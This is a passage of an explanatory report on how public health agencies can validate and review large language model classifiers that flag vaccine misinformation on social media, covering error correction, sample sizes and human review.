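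The model's labels may not add much, though. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive formulas for the precision of several methods. Applying them to 100,000 posts with 5% misinformation, 1,000 of them labelled by experts, gives these 95% margins of error:

| Method | GPT-5.1's rates (recall 0.935, specificity 0.739) | A more specific classifier (0.90, 0.99) |
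|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±4.0 points | ±0.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.7 points | ±0.8 points |
| The 1,000 expert labels alone | ±1.4 points | ±1.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with weighting | ±1.3 points | ±0.7 points |

With GPT-5.1's error rates, an agency would do better to ignore the model than to use either of the first two methods. *PPI++* (2023) introduced the weighted version, which relies less on the model when its labels are less informative. Even with this weighting, the 100,000 model labels add only as much precision as about 115 extra expert labels, compared with about 2,700 when the labels come from the more specific classifier.

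Agencies usually want to compare groups or months as well as estimate one overall share. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, is meant for this. It has four steps:

1. Experts label a random sample of posts. The chance of selection can vary between posts, but it must be known and above zero for every post.
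2. A statistical model learns to predict the experts' labels from the language model's labels and other information, such as the language of the post.
3. Every post gets a corrected value. For posts outside the sample, this is the prediction, g. For posts in the sample, it is g + (Y − g) / s, where Y is the expert's label (1 or 0) and s is the chance of selection.
4. The agency compares the average corrected values between groups or months.

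Suppose the prediction g is 0.2 and the sampling probability s is 0.01. An unsampled post keeps the value 0.2, a sampled post with misinformation gets 80.2, and a sampled post without it gets −19.8. These values are meaningless for individual posts. They are large because each sampled post represents 100 posts, and on average they cancel out the prediction errors. The agency can also sample a small language community more heavily without biasing the overall result.

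In one test, Egami and colleagues used Flan-UL2, an older open model, on 500 texts labelled for misinformation, and it classified 77.6% of them correctly. Prevalence estimated from the model's labels alone was wrong by nine percentage points. Estimates corrected with 100 expert labels had an average bias of about zero and a typical error of 4.3 points. This was a large improvement on the model alone, but only a modest one on the expert labels alone, which had a typical error of 5.0 points.

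Both methods require expert labels from the posts in question. A sample of last year's posts can't guarantee a correct result for this year's, and neither can a sample of Portuguese posts for Spanish ones. If the experts' labels are wrong, the corrected estimate will reproduce their mistakes. The methods' performance also varies for reasons that nobody fully understands. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that design-based supervised learning performed unexpectedly badly on some datasets, and could not identify a property of the data that predicted this.

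### How the choice of model changes the conclusion

The largest study of how labelling errors affect conclusions is *Large Language Model Hacking*, by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025). They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science research, including tasks on misinformation and stance. Using 18 models and several prompts per task, they produced 13 million labels. They then checked whether the models' labels led to the same conclusions as human labels on 2,361 hypotheses of the kind an agency might have, such as whether a label is more common in one group's texts than in another's.

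Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about a third of the time, and the smallest did so about half the time. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the comparisons where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. When the direction was right, the size was still off by 41% on average.

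High accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, a model with a weighted F1 of 0.93 still led to them half the time. Accuracy on individual posts doesn't show whether errors fall equally on the groups being compared, and a comparison can mislead if they don't.

The freedom to choose a model and prompt also makes it easy to get a preferred answer. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. An agency could do this without intending to mislead, by trying several prompts and keeping the one whose results seem most plausible. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) adds that models err in different directions, so changing models partway through a project could reverse its conclusion.

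These rates probably overstate the danger for an agency that considers the size of a difference as well as its significance. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong whenever the model's labels and the human labels gave results on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold, and errors were most common near that threshold. They also treated the human labels as correct, after removing texts on which annotators disagreed. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models did better, although the gains from size were shrinking.

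Using 100 human labels and no model kept the rate of false differences to around 10%, compared with 30% or more for uncorrected model labels. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning also greatly reduced false differences, but they increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. An agency that uses these corrections will seldom send a campaign to the wrong community, but it may overlook a community that needs one.

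## What should local experts check before a classifier is used?

Local experts should measure how much misinformation the classifier misses and how many other posts it wrongly flags, using a random sample of the posts it will label. They should do this separately for each language and platform, and compare the results with limits the agency set beforehand. The hardest part is measuring how much the classifier misses when misinformation is rare, which can take thousands of labelled posts.

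The procedure below has seven steps. Nobody seems to have tested whether agencies that follow such a procedure make better decisions, so each step has to be justified separately.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State the decision that the labels will inform and the error rates it can tolerate | Judgement, with some arithmetic |
| 2. Adapt the label definitions with local reviewers | Mostly judgement, plus the experience of a few teams |
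| 3. Draw a random sample for each language and platform, including posts the classifier did not flag | Mathematics |
| 4. Have two people label each post without seeing the model's answer | Experiment |
| 5. Settle disagreements, but keep the original labels | Judgement |
| 6. Report errors for each group | Tests in which pooled results hid failures |
| 7. Accept, restrict or reject the use | Judgement |

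### Deciding which errors are tolerable

An agency should set the minimum scores it will accept before it sees any results, because almost any score can look acceptable afterwards. Normolle, Ruffin and Brenner (2007), in *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers*, recommend this for new medical screening tests, arguing that an early trial should check whether a test reaches the minimum sensitivity and specificity that would justify going further. Setting those minimums requires explicit assumptions about prevalence and the consequences of each kind of error.

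The minimum acceptable specificity can be set by how many flagged posts staff can read. Suppose an agency collects 10,000 vaccine posts a week, 500 of them contain misinformation, and its staff can read 1,000 flagged posts. A classifier with a recall of 0.85 would correctly flag 425 posts, so staff could read at most 575 false alarms from the other 9,500 posts. Its specificity would therefore have to be at least 0.94. GPT-5.1's specificity on the Brazilian WhatsApp messages was 0.739, which would produce about 2,480 false alarms a week.

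The minimum acceptable recall depends more on the decision the classifier will inform. An agency that wants to know which rumours are common can tolerate many missed posts, since a common rumour appears in many others, unless the classifier misses every post about one rumour. An agency that wants to compare communities needs similar error rates in each, which is a stricter requirement than a low average error rate.

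### Adapting the definitions

Local reviewers should try the definitions on real posts before the final test. The four medical professionals who labelled the WhatsApp messages had never done this kind of work. dos Santos and colleagues first had each of them label 50 messages, then used the disagreements to revise the guidelines. The reviewers labelled another 50 and then 300 more, by which point their agreement (kappa) was 0.65. It was 0.62 on the final 950 messages, so practice made their labels reasonably consistent, but they still disagreed on many messages.

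People from the community may also want categories that outsiders would not think of. In 2022, New York City's health department and its partners held 28 small-group conversations about vaccine decisions and community resources during COVID-19. Community workers then wrote the codebook for these conversations (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*). One of its 20 labels was for health education and support from community organisations. An agency could use that information to decide who should deliver its message, but a codebook that recorded only false claims would have missed it.

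Any change to the codebook has to go into the model's prompt as well. The team should then leave the posts it used to write the definitions and the prompt out of the test, since including them would inflate the score.

### Why the sample must include unflagged posts

A team that checks only flagged posts can measure precision but not recall, because the misinformation the classifier missed is in the unflagged posts. Medical researchers have the same problem, known as verification bias, when they check the diagnosis mainly in patients who tested positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example in which researchers had verified the diagnosis of only 97 of the 6,745 patients who tested negative. Statistical corrections work poorly when such a small group contains few missed cases. A better design is to verify a random sample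 of the negatives from the start. For social media posts this takes only reading time, though in medicine it may expose healthy people to an unnecessary procedure.

The team should also sample posts that never received a label, either because the relevance filter removed them or because the model gave no usable answer, which happened often to Cardenuto and colleagues. Any misinformation that people find among these posts counts as missed.

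### How many posts to label

The usual formula for the number of misinformation posts needed to estimate recall is

n = 1.96² × R × (1 − R) / d²

where R is the expected recall and d is the margin of error. For a recall of 0.85 and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.0025, or about 196. The team doesn't know in advance which posts contain misinformation, so it has to label enough random posts to find that many.

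| Prevalence | Random posts for a margin of 5 points | Random posts for a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 650 | 160 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 490 |
| 5% | 3,920 | 980 |
| 1% | 19,600 | 4,900 |

These numbers are for one language on one platform, and they are slightly too low because the formula is an approximation. The exact method in Bujang (2023), *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, would raise the 196 posts to about 215. His largest sample is 26,580 people, for estimating a sensitivity of 0.70 to within 2.5 percentage points at 5% prevalence, and he advises against recruiting that many people only to show that a test is mediocre.

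### Reducing the number

A team can label fewer posts by sampling some kinds more heavily and then weighting each labelled post by the number of posts it represents.

*Accuracy of the Whooley questions and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* describes a study of pregnant women that used this design. The researchers planned to ask a few short screening questions, then interview 54% of the women who screened positive and 6% of those who screened negative. They expected to find 185 women with depression in 600 interviews. At the 9% prevalence they assumed, a random sample of 600 would have included 54.

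Labeling extra posts that the classifier flagged gives a better estimate of precision but helps little with recall, because the main uncertainty is how much misinformation remains among the unflagged posts. Suppose prevalence is 5%, recall is 0.85 and specificity is 0.95. The classifier would flag 9% of posts, and only about eight in every 1,000 unflagged posts would contain misinformation. Even with the best split of labels between flagged and unflagged posts, the team would need about 3,600 labels instead of 3,920.

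A second, broader screen saves much more. It could be a different model with instructions to flag anything doubtful, together with a list of local rumours and code words from the reviewers. Suppose it picks out another 10% of posts, and these contain 80% of the misinformation that the classifier missed. The team could then reach the same margin of error with half as many labels:

| Posts | Share of all posts | Share that are misinformation | Number to label |
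|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 9% | 47% | 230 |
| Flagged only by the broader screen | 10% | 6% | 700 |
| Flagged by neither | 81% | 0.2% | 1,030 |
| Total | 100% | 5% | 1,960 |

To calculate recall, the team first multiplies the second and third columns to get the misinformation in each group as a share of all posts. This share is 4.25% for posts the classifier flagged, 0.6% for posts only the broader screen flagged, and 0.15% for posts neither flagged. Recall is 4.25 / (4.25 + 0.6 + 0.15), or 0.85.

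The last group is the weak point because its 1,030 posts would contain only about two with misinformation. If the team found none, it would estimate recall at 0.88, and if it found five, it would estimate 0.81. With so few missed posts, the calculated margin of error is only approximate.

### What 200 posts can show

Many teams will want to label about 200 posts. At 5% prevalence, a random sample of this size contains about ten misinformation posts. If the classifier finds eight of them, that is weak evidence of high recall, because a classifier with a true recall of only 0.60 would find at least eight about one time in six.

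Labelling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts is not enough to estimate recall reliably. Even if reviewers found no misinformation in the 100 unflagged posts, up to about 3% of all unflagged posts could still contain it. For the classifier in the previous example, recall could then be as low as 0.61.

The same random sample of 200 would measure specificity to within about three percentage points if the true value is 0.95. It would easily identify a classifier with a specificity of 0.74, which would wrongly flag about 50 of the posts. Labelling the sample would also show whether reviewers can apply the definitions. It therefore makes sense to label 200 posts first and continue only if the classifier still looks usable.

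### Labelling without the model's answer

Experts might try to save time by having reviewers confirm or correct the model's labels. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled excerpts from the New York conversations and from a similar series in Boston. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, and others saw none.

The model's suggestions didn't save time. People took an average of 54 seconds per New York excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The suggestions made people more confident, but they also changed the labels, because people tended to accept what the model proposed. When the researchers scored the models against these labels, the models appeared significantly more accurate than when scored against independent labels.

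Experts judging factual claims might be harder to sway than the experiment's crowdworkers, who judged themes that were open to interpretation. But hiding the model's answer from the experts takes no extra work, so there is little reason to risk influencing them.

Reviewers can still benefit from seeing the model's answer after they have recorded their own. *WhoSaidIt (2026)*, a multilingual labelling project, revealed the model's answer at that point, which exposed some labels that people had overlooked. An expert then reviewed a set of posts focused on disagreements. In validation, however, if reviewers reconsider only the posts on which they disagreed with the model, every yes-or-no label they change raises the model's score. They should also reconsider a similar number of posts on which they agreed.

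When the two reviewers disagree, a third can decide, ideally someone with the expertise the post requires. The team should also keep the original labels so that it can score disputed posts separately.

### Accepting, restricting or rejecting the use

The team should compare the whole margin of error with the agency's minimums, which in this invented example are 0.80 for recall and 0.94 for specificity. The brackets show 95% intervals.

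| Language | Misinformation found | Recall | Specificity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 176 of 200 | 0.88 (0.83–0.92) | 0.96 (0.95–0.97) | Accept |
| B | 174 of 200 | 0.87 (0.82–0.91) | 0.85 (0.84–0.86) | Restrict |
| C | 12 of 20 | 0.60 (0.39–0.78) | 0.97 (0.95–0.98) | Reject |

In language B, the classifier finds enough misinformation but raises more false alarms than the staff can read. The agency could use it on only the most widely viewed posts, have a person check each flag, and leave its raw counts out of any chart. In language C, 20 misinformation posts are enough to reject the classifier because even the top of the interval is below the limit. Accepting it would have required many more of these posts.

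A single pooled score would have hidden these differences. But small differences between groups may be due to chance. If the team measures recall to within five points in each of two languages, the difference in recall has a margin of error of about seven points.

### The alternative annotator test

Even a good reviewer sometimes disagrees with the majority, so it can be hard to tell whether a model's score is low by human standards. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with individual people. Their test has four steps:

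1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 posts, and so does the model.
2. The team sets aside one person, whom we can call Ana. For each post, it counts how many of the other people agree with the model and how many agree with Ana. Whoever has the higher count gets a point, and in a tie both do.
3. A statistical test checks whether the model's share of points is higher than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance favours the model because its labels are cheaper.
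4. The team repeats this for each person and corrects for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose Ana and the model tie on 80 of 100 posts, Ana does better on 12, and the model does better on 8. Ana does at least as well as the model on a 0.92 share of the posts, and the model does at least as well as Ana on a 0.88 share. With an allowance of 0.2, the model clearly succeeds against Ana. With an allowance of 0.1, it fails, because its shortfall of 0.04 is too close to the limit for a sample of 100.

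The choice of ε is therefore a judgement that can decide the result. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers, mainly because experts cost more. This lets a model fall further short of a doctor than of a crowdworker, which seems too generous when mistakes could affect public health.

The basic test can also pass a classifier that misses all the misinformation, if misinformation is rare. Suppose five of 100 posts contain misinformation and everyone labels them correctly. A classifier that flags nothing ties with each person on the other 95 posts, so it passes even with ε at 0.1, despite a recall of zero. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. In this example, the five misinformation posts would count as much as the other 95 together, and the classifier would fail. But the weighted sample would be only as informative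 as about 19 equally weighted posts, so an agency would need far more than 100 posts.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) present a newer version that doesn't require the same people to label every post. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's and checks whether agreement falls. By default, a model passes if the test shows that disagreement rises by less than 10%. About 100 items were often enough, though yes-or-no labels required more. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, none of them about vaccines. With the best prompt for each, models passed in 95 of 201 combinations.

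One dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations recorded the annotators' age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. This supports reporting results by group, although the comparison doesn't show whether a model mislabels some groups' posts more often, only how well it matches each group's judgements.

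Either test is worth adding to the procedure if a third person can label some of the posts. Passing would show that a model can replace one reviewer, but not that its recall is high enough for the agency's decision. Neither test can detect mistakes that the model shares with the reviewers.

### Why one validation is not enough

The argument for repeating the check comes from medical AI. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) criticise the usual practice of testing a model on one or a few outside datasets and then treating it as reliable everywhere. They propose testing it at each site before use and at intervals afterwards. For example, they would ask how a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, where the patients,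 care and record-keeping are so different.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why one good result isn't enough: patients differ between places, measurements differ, and both change over time. Social media has close equivalents of all three. Communities spread different rumours, platforms and collection methods supply different posts, and rumours change over time.

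Both papers make arguments rather than report trials of repeated validation. *From bedside to bench* agrees that no tool is ever "fully validated" but still considers external validation essential for tools used beyond the setting where they were developed. An agency can use published tests to rule out weak models with little effort before it asks local reviewers to label anything.

Health researchers already apply this caution to translated questionnaires. *The Spanish language version of the TAPS tool* describes a plan to validate a substance use questionnaire in Spanish, with a target of 1,000 people, rather than assume that it works because the English version does.

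Youssef and colleagues also recommend a period in "silent mode", when the model runs on real data but nobody acts on its output. An agency could do this for a few weeks while reviewers label a sample. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* adds that the amount of validation should depend on the consequences of using the model.

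### When to check again

The following triggers are mostly a matter of judgement, based on the kinds of change that have altered classifiers' results.

| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | Run it on the existing labelled posts, then label a fresh random sample |
| New vaccine or official recommendation | Update the definitions and any old labels that depend on them, then add recent posts |
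| New rumour, nickname or code word | Search for posts that contain it and check whether the classifier understands them |
| New platform, language or community | Repeat the full procedure |
| Change in how the agency collects posts | Label a fresh random sample |
| Sudden change in the share flagged or unanswered | Read a random sample before reporting a trend |
| Three months without a check | Label a small random sample |

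The three-month interval is a rough guess, based partly on the 90-day retraining that kept Müller and Salathé's classifier up to date. Posts found by searching for a rumour are not a random sample, so the team should exclude them from its overall estimate of recall.

Garg and Fetzer suggest that health agencies and fact-checkers build shared sets of test claims for high-risk languages and topics, record each version, and rerun them as models change. They also propose publishing the sets, which would let small agencies share the work. But published claims and their labels may end up in a new model's training data and inflate its score, so it would be safer to keep some of them private.

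### Objections

The most obvious objection to validation is the time it takes. If each label takes 54 to 72 seconds, as in the New York and Boston experiment, two people would need a combined 118 to 157 hours to label 3,920 posts. The broader screen would cut this to between 59 and 79 hours, but the agency would have to repeat the work for each language and platform. For some projects, this is too much. An agency that collects only 2,000 posts a month could read them all in less time than a full validation would take, so it wouldn't need a classifier. For an agency with millions of posts, validation would take far less time per post classified. Agencies between these extremes can accept a wider margin of error and use the classifier only to suggest posts for people to read.

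In small languages, nobody may be available to label posts. If there is only one expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting less expert people and testing whether they or the model agree better with the expert. An agency can also split the work between native speakers and clinicians who read translations. If an agency can't find anyone who understands the posts, it also can't check individual flags or write a reply that people will trust, so it should spend its money on finding local partners first.

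There is little time for these checks during an outbreak, but two people could label 200 posts in three to four hours each. That is enough to show whether the classifier's specificity is too low to be usable or the prompt fails in the local language. The agency could then use the classifier provisionally while reviewers label the larger sample, with a person reading each flagged post before anyone acts on it. The agency should not compare communities or report trends until the reviewers finish. Agencies can avoid much of the delay by agreeing on definitions and recruiting reviewers before an outbreak.

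Local validation will still be necessary as models improve. Better models have already reduced some errors and narrowed some of the gaps between languages, but strong recent models still had mixed results in the tests by Omar and colleagues. With its best prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on eight of 17, and the outcome depended more on the dataset than on the model. Newer models may do better, but even one that understood every post would need the agency's definition of misinformation. The agency also can't know how well a model works on its own posts without labelling some.

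Validating a better model takes fewer posts. Estimating a recall of 0.95 to within five percentage points takes about 73 misinformation posts, compared with 196 for a model with lower recall. If 5% of posts are misinformation, experts would need to check about 1,460 random posts to find those 73.

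## How do health agencies use the labels, and where do people review them?

Health agencies mainly use the labels to write reports and alerts, and other people then decide how to respond. The Africa Infodemic Response Alliance, the best-documented system in current use, has analysts review the data by hand and asks local partners for context. Most other published systems are prototypes, and nobody seems to have measured whether these monitoring systems raise vaccination or trust. How much review a label needs depends on how the agency plans to respond. An agency can answer a common question on fairly weak evidence, but it should never act against an individual because of a label.

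### Systems that agencies have used

The alliance began in 2020 under WHO's leadership. Its members include UNICEF and Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, and it works with fact-checkers such as Africa Check. According to Mandefro (2025), in *Africa Infodemic Response Alliance (hosted by the World Health Organization)*, the alliance uses commercial tools to track news and social media, while its own web platform sorts content into health categories, adds a location and translates it. The platform accepts text, voice notes, videos and WhatsApp messages, and its AI translation covers more than 200 languages. Members receive a weekly report on trends, and an alert when a worrying story appears. Users of the platform can choose a ready-made reply from a WHO-approved catalogue.

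Analysts check the data manually. Health ministries and fact-checkers in each country supply information that the tools miss, especially from offline conversations and closed messaging apps, and community members advise on language and culture. The alliance introduced these checks partly to correct its own analysts' biases. Mandefro doesn't report how accurate the labels are or how often reviewers overturn them, and the article's favourable assessment of AI comes from the alliance itself.

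Reviewers have to be able to read or hear the original post because machine translation can change its meaning. In tests for *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), Google's Gemini translated sentences into English from Nigerian Fulfulde, a West African language. It translated a sentence meaning "Several measures are commonly used to quantify mortality" as "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll." A classifier that received the English would probably flag it as misinformation, and a reviewer who read only the English would agree. In another example, a complaint of chest pain became "My heart is aching and I am very troubled." An agency could miss a report of a possible side effect that way. These selected examples from one model don't show how often such errors happen or whether the alliance's own translation makes them.

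WHO's earlier platform, EARS, worked on a larger scale but with fewer languages. It collected public posts every day in nine languages and sorted them into 41 narrow categories of COVID-19 conversation. Analysts could search the posts without asking a data scientist and filter them by features such as gender. They looked for growing topics and for "information voids", subjects on which people have questions but can find little reliable information. The categories recorded what people were discussing, so a rise in one did not necessarily mean a rise in false claims.

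White and colleagues found that the EARS classifier, an older kind of machine learning, had better precision and recall than keyword searches in both English and Spanish. They did not make this comparison in the other seven languages, so analysts using those would have had to trust the categories without it. EARS has since closed or is no longer maintained, but its approach has spread to other diseases. WHO has also released categories for mpox and respiratory infections, according to CIR Magazine's *New infodemic management tools to support pandemic preparedness*. A country can use such lists with whatever software it has.

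### Prototypes and studies of past posts

*LISTEN* describes a prototype that collects posts from X every week about diseases such as measles, mpox and cancer. Open-weight models, prompted with 17 labelled examples, flag misinformation and sort it by theme (symptoms, transmission, treatment or other). Public health experts helped define the themes. On a hand-labelled sample, accuracy was 0.907, recall 0.833 and precision 0.556.

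The precision matters most for review, because it means that 44% of the flagged posts were false alarms. The three scores imply that about 11% of the test posts were misinformation, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of 0.89. The scores are also consistent with a sample containing as few as six misinformation posts, in which case the model found five of them and its recall is very uncertain.

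LISTEN gathered about 21,000 posts from July 2022 to June 2025, an average of 135 a week. If the test scores held, it would flag about 23 posts a week, ten of them wrongly, and miss two or three that contained misinformation. At a minute per post, one person could read all 135 in a little over two hours. With so few posts, an agency has no good reason to act on flagged posts that no one has read.

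Prospective users of LISTEN liked seeing the model's reasons for each label. These reasons could help reviewers spot a misreading, but they could also sway them, so reviewers should record their own answer before seeing them. The users also suggested adding tools to counter the flagged messages. If LISTEN countered messages automatically at its present precision, it would often send corrections to people who had said nothing false.

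The Japanese system for the HPV vaccine has two parts, a chatbot for the public and a report generator for medical institutions. In *Japanese-Language AI Agent System for Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Infoveillance and Public Communication*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the system 132,874 Japanese posts from X, along with official documents, news and research papers. A language model labels each post's stance, flags claims that contradict the scientific consensus and writes a short statement of each false claim. The system then combines charts and summaries into a report in Japanese and English.

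Three experts scored reports covering four months of 2020. On a scale from 0 to 5, the reports averaged 4.88 for correctness and 4.12 for helpfulness. These are good scores for the finished documents, but they don't measure how many posts the model mislabelled. A report can correctly describe a chart even if the chart counts jokes as opposition to vaccines. The article gives no accuracy figures for the stance or misinformation labels.

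Liu and colleagues' *Correction* (2026) discloses that 137 of the 139 messages used to test the chatbot were in English, so less of the evidence is in Japanese than the article first suggested. It also explains that the stance classifier has no "unclear" label, so it must label ambiguous posts as supportive, opposed or neutral. Members of the research team wrote the test messages, and no hospital or member of the public has used the system in practice. The reports do not feed automatically into the chatbot, so a false trend in a report would not change what the chatbot tells people.

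*Using large language models to understand the public discourse towards vaccination* is a retrospective study in which GPT-4 labelled the stance of 1.7 million Portuguese tweets from Brazil, posted between 2013 and 2019. Almost half (47%) were neutral. Opposition grew over the period and was highest in 2019, around the time measles returned to the country. Tweets from some states, including Rio de Janeiro and Rio Grande do Sul, were consistently less favourable, and a result like this might lead a ministry to send a campaign there.

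The researchers compared trends in stance, vaccination coverage and measles cases and found no clear pattern, though stance often became less favourable after measles cases rose. They suggest that stance may be related to falling coverage and recommend monitoring it in real time, but an indicator that falls after an outbreak has started is not much use as a warning. The comparison also can't show whether the tweets influenced anyone's decision to vaccinate.

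*A Custom Keyword Tool for Improving the Quality of Social Media Monitoring* (Bucci, Lamprianou and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that uses a keyword filter instead of a language model to find posts about vaccine safety. It is intended for agencies without the money or staff for full social listening. The team used BERT and GPT-3 to suggest extra keywords, and three vaccine experts judged samples of posts for each one. The team was satisfied with the filter's specificity but did not test its sensitivity, so an agency that adopted it would not know how many relevant posts it missed.

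### Has any of this improved vaccination?

For African languages, Hu, Oppong and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Processing Technologies for Public Health in Africa*, reviewed 54 academic studies published up to October 2024. Fifty of them introduced a new system:

| Stage of development | Systems |
|---|---|
| Prototype, tested only for technical performance | 44 |
| Tested by experts or a small group of users | 5 |
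| In full use | 1 |

The only system in full use was a Facebook Messenger chatbot about vaccine hesitancy in Kenya and Nigeria, which also collected data on users' concerns. Only one of the 54 studies was about detecting misinformation. Forty of the studies covered English, seven Swahili, three Hausa and one Yoruba. These counts exclude the alliance's platform because Hu and colleagues surveyed projects outside the academic literature separately.

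Eight of the 54 studies attempted some kind of health evaluation, and two found a benefit. In one, participants' mood improved, and in the other, participants became more likely to say they intended to get vaccinated. The stronger intention is encouraging, but some people who intend to get vaccinated never do. It also seems to have come from talking to people rather than from labelling their posts.

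Cianciulli, Santoro and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technologies Against Health Misinformation*, found a similar gap worldwide. More than half of the 63 studies they examined were about monitoring, and only one came from WHO's African region. They criticise the field for relying on proxy outcomes, which are substitutes for the result that matters. An example is measuring a classifier's accuracy instead of the number of people vaccinated.

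Monitoring may still be useful, but its effect is hard to measure because reports only help if someone acts on them, and vaccination also depends on supply, clinics and the news. An agency could run a fair test by giving the reports to districts in random order, some several months before others, and comparing their vaccination rates. Until one does, the case for these systems depends on whether their output is accurate enough and whether staff find it useful.

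### Matching the review to the response

No experiment seems to have compared different amounts of review, so this table is based on judgement. The review becomes stricter as mistakes become harder to undo and as the harm falls more heavily on one person.

| Response | Review before acting | Harm from a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly trend report | Local experts read a random sample and correct the counts for each language | A campaign goes to the wrong community, or a real rise goes unnoticed |
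| Answer to a common question | A native speaker confirms the question, and a health professional approves the answer | Usually small, unless the answer itself is wrong |
| Public rebuttal | A clinician checks the claim, and a local reviewer reads the original posts and estimates how many people have seen them | The agency spreads an obscure rumour or denies something true |
| Report to a platform | Two people read the post in context and compare it with the platform's rules | Someone loses a lawful opinion or a true story |
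| Action that affects an individual | A label is not sufficient grounds, however many people have reviewed it | An innocent person loses a job, faces the police or stops speaking |

A trend report does little direct harm, but it can lead an agency to spend its budget in the wrong places. The agency therefore needs error rates from local validation before it compares communities. When misinformation is as rare as it was in the Tarrant County samples, false alarms may account for all of a week's rise. WHO and UNICEF's *How to build an infodemic insights report in six steps* (2023) has teams analyse several data sources, define risk criteria and then combine the findings. For example, if posts about a vaccine shortage increase, the agency can call clinics to check whether there is one.

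Answering questions is the safest way to act quickly, because if a classifier mistakes a rhetorical question for a sincere one, the agency has still published an accurate answer that somebody else may need. The alliance's catalogue of approved replies also saves time, since experts can check an answer once and many countries can use it. A person still has to choose the right reply, because a general statement that vaccines are safe won't help someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe in pregnancy.

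### When a rebuttal backfires

A public rebuttal can introduce a rumour to people who had never heard it. Let N be the number of people who see the rebuttal and h the number of them who had already heard the rumour. If the rebuttal persuades a share a of those h people to stop believing it, and leads a share b of the others to start, it reduces belief overall only if

a × h > b × (N − h)

Suppose that a is 20%, b is 0.1% and the rebuttal reaches 500,000 people. If 50,000 of them had heard the rumour, 10,000 would stop believing it and 450 would start. If only 2,000 had heard it, 400 would stop and 498 would start. With these invented figures, the rebuttal breaks even if about 2,500 people had already heard the rumour. In practice, b may often be close to zero, but even then the agency would have taken up half a million people's attention with a claim that hardly any of them had heard. Replying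 only in the groups where the rumour is spreading avoids most of the problem, because it makes N smaller.

The number of flagged posts is a poor guide to how many people a rumour has reached, because one popular video may have been seen by a million people and a hundred other posts by almost nobody. Reviewers therefore need view counts as well as labels. In closed groups, they need local partners who can tell them whether people are talking about the rumour.

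Denying a true report of a side effect is probably worse than publicising a false one. The person affected may not seek treatment, vaccine safety staff may miss a pattern, and the agency's next statement will be less credible. An agency could easily make this mistake if it relied on labels like those in the Taiwanese codebook, which listed a story of menstrual changes as fabricated.

A reviewer usually can't tell from a post whether a vaccine caused a symptom, so it is best to treat a first-hand account of a symptom as a possible safety report, whatever label the model gave it. The agency can tell the person who posted it how to report the symptom and when to see a doctor, and can share the pattern of symptoms with safety staff without naming anyone. If the post also claims that the vaccine is killing thousands of people, reviewers can judge that claim separately.

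Reports to platforms need more care because the person who wrote the post may lose it or their account. If an agency forwarded all of LISTEN's flags, about ten of the 23 reports each week would concern posts without misinformation. Two reviewers would catch many of these errors, but they could still report a post because a reviewer dislikes the opinion in it. The agency should therefore name the rule that each post breaks and keep a record of its reports so that it can withdraw mistaken ones.

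### What WHO and its experts recommend

In April 2025, WHO published *Social listening in infodemic management for public health emergencies*, its ethical guidance for governments, organisations and individuals. WHO's definition of social listening covers both a ministry that runs its own model and one that pays a company for a weekly chart.

WHO's announcement of its social listening guidance, reproduced in HIFA's *WHO EPI-WIN : Launch of Social listening in infodemic management* (2025), names four risks: breaches of privacy, misuse of data, harm to vulnerable groups and loss of trust in health institutions. The guidance sets out ethical principles and actions to put them into practice. Its lead writers and WHO colleagues defended the approach in a 2026 commentary. According to the University of Zurich's *New publication in BMJ Public Health*, they call for human oversight of AI analysis,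 openness about what agencies collect, and a say for affected communities in decisions. They argue that these safeguards make social listening more effective because people who feel watched may stop cooperating. This is plausible, but the commentary does not test it, and its writers helped produce the guidance.

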